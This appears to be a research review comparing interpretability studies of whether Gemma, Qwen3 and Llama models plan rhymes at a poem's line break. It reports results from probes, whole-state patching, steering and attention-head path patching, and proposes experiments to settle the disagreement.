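In the follow-up, Jacopin stopped the poem at the line break and had the model write the whole fourth line, because a prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves almost nothing to plan. Steering Gemma 2 2B towards "around" at the line break made it the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with "around" and keeps the original rhyme.

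This intervention still used a CLT feature, which may have been the wrong one. So Jacopin also replaced Gemma's entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the last word of the third line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment had enough lines to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

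The line break contains some information about the word before it, since the states from the two poems differed, but Gemma doesn't seem to use that information for the rhyme. Missing features can't explain this result because the patch carried over everything at that token. The result is the best evidence that Gemma has no plan at its line break. Jacopin could not repeat the test on Llama because it rhymed too rarely on such poems.

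### What probes find at the line break

Ma and Rui studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know both where a model holds information about the rhyme and where it uses that information. For the first question, they trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the internal state $h$ at one token and layer:

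$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The probe learns the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$, which give every possible word a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ma and Rui trained the probe on 1,000 couplets and tested it on 200. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict upcoming words in ordinary text. Those probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than guessing from word frequencies. The rhyme probes did much better, even though the rhyme also came about eight tokens after the line break on average.

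To test whether the line break holds more information than other nearby tokens, Ma and Rui compared probes on the line break with probes on the first token of the second line. The largest gap in accuracy between the two grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the largest models had a clear gap, but models with up to 8 billion parameters did not.

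These gaps alone don't establish that planning at the line break appears as models grow. If the line break attends to the last word of the first line, a probe there can recover the rhyme even if nothing later in the model uses it.

### Where patching changes the rhyme

To find out what the models use, Ma and Rui patched whole states between pairs of prompts. The first lines in each pair differed only in their last words: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, or fright and fear. The two words in each pair are close in meaning, so a patch should mainly change the sound. In one case, a line ending in "fright" received the state from "fear", and the model ended the couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear."

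They generated 20 completions per pair, or 100 for each patch. The table gives the share of completions with the new rhyme for some of the models when they patched every layer at one token.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% (3–14%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% (3–14%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% (3–14%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% (0–5%) |
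| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% (0–4%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% (0–4%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% (57–75%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% (0–4%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% (1–7%) |

Only Gemma 3 27B clearly changed its rhyme when Ma and Rui patched the line break. The last word of the first line kept its original sound, so the two tokens indicated different rhymes, and Gemma used the line break's rhyme in two thirds of cases. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B almost never did, although probes could detect the rhyme at their line breaks too.

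When Gemma 3 27B was patched one layer at a time, patches at the last word worked well in early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30. Patches at the line break began to work around the same layer and peaked at 63% in layer 33, with an interval of 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, the last word remained the effective position in later layers.

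#### Five heads that carry the sound

Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads behind the handoff, ranking those in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the line break attended to the last word. The top five were heads 14, 15 and 29 in layer 28 and heads 4 and 5 in layer 30. Three of these five gave the last word at least 95% of their attention.

Changing any single head had no measurable effect, and changing the top three together had almost none. When Ma and Rui replaced the outputs of all five heads with those from the other prompt, the new rhyme appeared in 46% of completions.

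They then used path patching, which isolates one route through a model. First they ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced, and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. Then they ran the original prompt with its own last word's state, inserting only those outputs. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole line-break state. Adding more heads lowered the rate to 47% with ten and 32% with fifteen, so the extra heads seem to have interfered.

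This is much stronger evidence than the attention shifts in Gemma 2 2B because it tests what the heads' outputs cause. These heads carry the sound forward to the line break before the second line begins, while the heads in Gemma 2 2B attended back from the end of the poem.

The result doesn't show that Gemma 3 27B has chosen a rhyme word by then. Replacing MLP outputs at the line break never produced the new rhyme. In Haiku's graph, features for a rhyme sound activate features for candidate words at the line break. If Gemma did the same, we might expect its MLPs there to have some effect, although they might work only together with the heads.

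#### Controls and a check by steering

A patch could change a rhyme just by disrupting the model. When Ma and Rui replaced the last word's state with zeros or with a state from a sentence about the weather, the new rhyme almost never appeared. Those controls were run at the last word and don't directly cover the line break. The controls using randomly chosen heads and heads that attend to the comma are better for the line break, and neither produced the new rhyme at all.

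Steering gave the same result with far more data. Ma and Rui used Maar and colleagues' method, with 100 first lines for each of ten rhyme families. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of completions when applied between layers 30 and 40. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, steering at the line break had no clear effect.

### How secure the Gemma 3 27B result is

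The patching result comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates from 40% to 90% in layer 33, so the exact figure is uncertain. The steering result makes it unlikely that the handoff is specific to those pairs. The printed prompts also include the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Gemma didn't choose those words, so the experiment can't show whether it would have started the line differently for another rhyme.

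The model families also differ in how they tokenize the end of a line. Gemma has separate tokens for the comma and the line break, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them into one, which might make it harder for those models to store a rhyme there. This can't be the full explanation, because the smaller Gemma 3 models tokenize text the same way as the largest and show no effect. Using couplets with no comma at the end of the first line would remove the difference.

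Three Qwen3 models have rates of 7% at the line break, with intervals of 3% to 14%, although Ma and Rui describe Gemma 3 27B as the only model whose interval there excludes zero. Zero is a poor comparison because a model can produce the other rhyme by accident. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 produced it more often after a patch at the line break than after one at the last word, which looks more like chance than planning. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if 100 completions from five pairs were independent. Testing more pairs and comparing the results with the unpatched rate would show whether a small effect exists.

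Ma and Rui suggest that the line break might influence the rhyme only when a researcher inserts a conflicting state there. An experiment by Maar and colleagues makes this less likely. They blocked attention to the last word, the line break or both in Gemma 3 27B. The model rhymed poorly when both were blocked but well when it could attend to either one. So Gemma can apparently get the rhyme from the line break without an inserted state, but it doesn't need the line break when it can attend to the last word.

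Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. One of Gemma's sparse-autoencoder features responds to words that rhyme with "night". It tends to be active at the line break after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, but not after the second, when the model no longer needs the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't noticeably active at line breaks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama apparently doesn't use this position even though it is much larger than Gemma 2 9B, so size alone can't explain which models do.

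### An experiment to decide between the two studies

The conflict is partly about words, because the April paper applies "planning site" to the token just before the rhyme.

| | Jacopin | Ma and Rui |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 2 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Main intervention | CLT features | whole internal states |
| Where it changed the rhyme | the last token before the rhyme | the last word of the first line, and the line break in Gemma 3 27B |
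| Planning in small models | yes, at least in Gemma 2 2B | no sign of it at the line break |
| Methods without a transcoder | they fail | they work |

To settle the remaining questions, researchers should use both methods on the same model and poems. In Gemma 2 2B, they could patch the whole state at the last word of the rhyming line, at the line break and just before the missing rhyme, then steer CLT features at the same tokens and count new rhymes the same way each time. Jacopin has already done the line-break part in a follow-up, and the result agrees with Ma and Rui. The patch at the last word would add the most. If it changed the rhyme, the April claim about residual-stream methods would be wrong for the model it was based on, and the null result at the line break would be more convincing.

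It is not yet known whether Gemma 3 27B holds only a rhyme sound at the line break or also a chosen word. Researchers could test this by patching in the state from a first line that has the same rhyme sound but usually leads to a different ending, such as "light" instead of "night". There is already some evidence for a word, since Maar and colleagues had some success steering this model between those two endings by intervening at the line break. But their couplets strongly suggested one ending, so the steering vector may have carried the topic of those lines rather than a chosen word.
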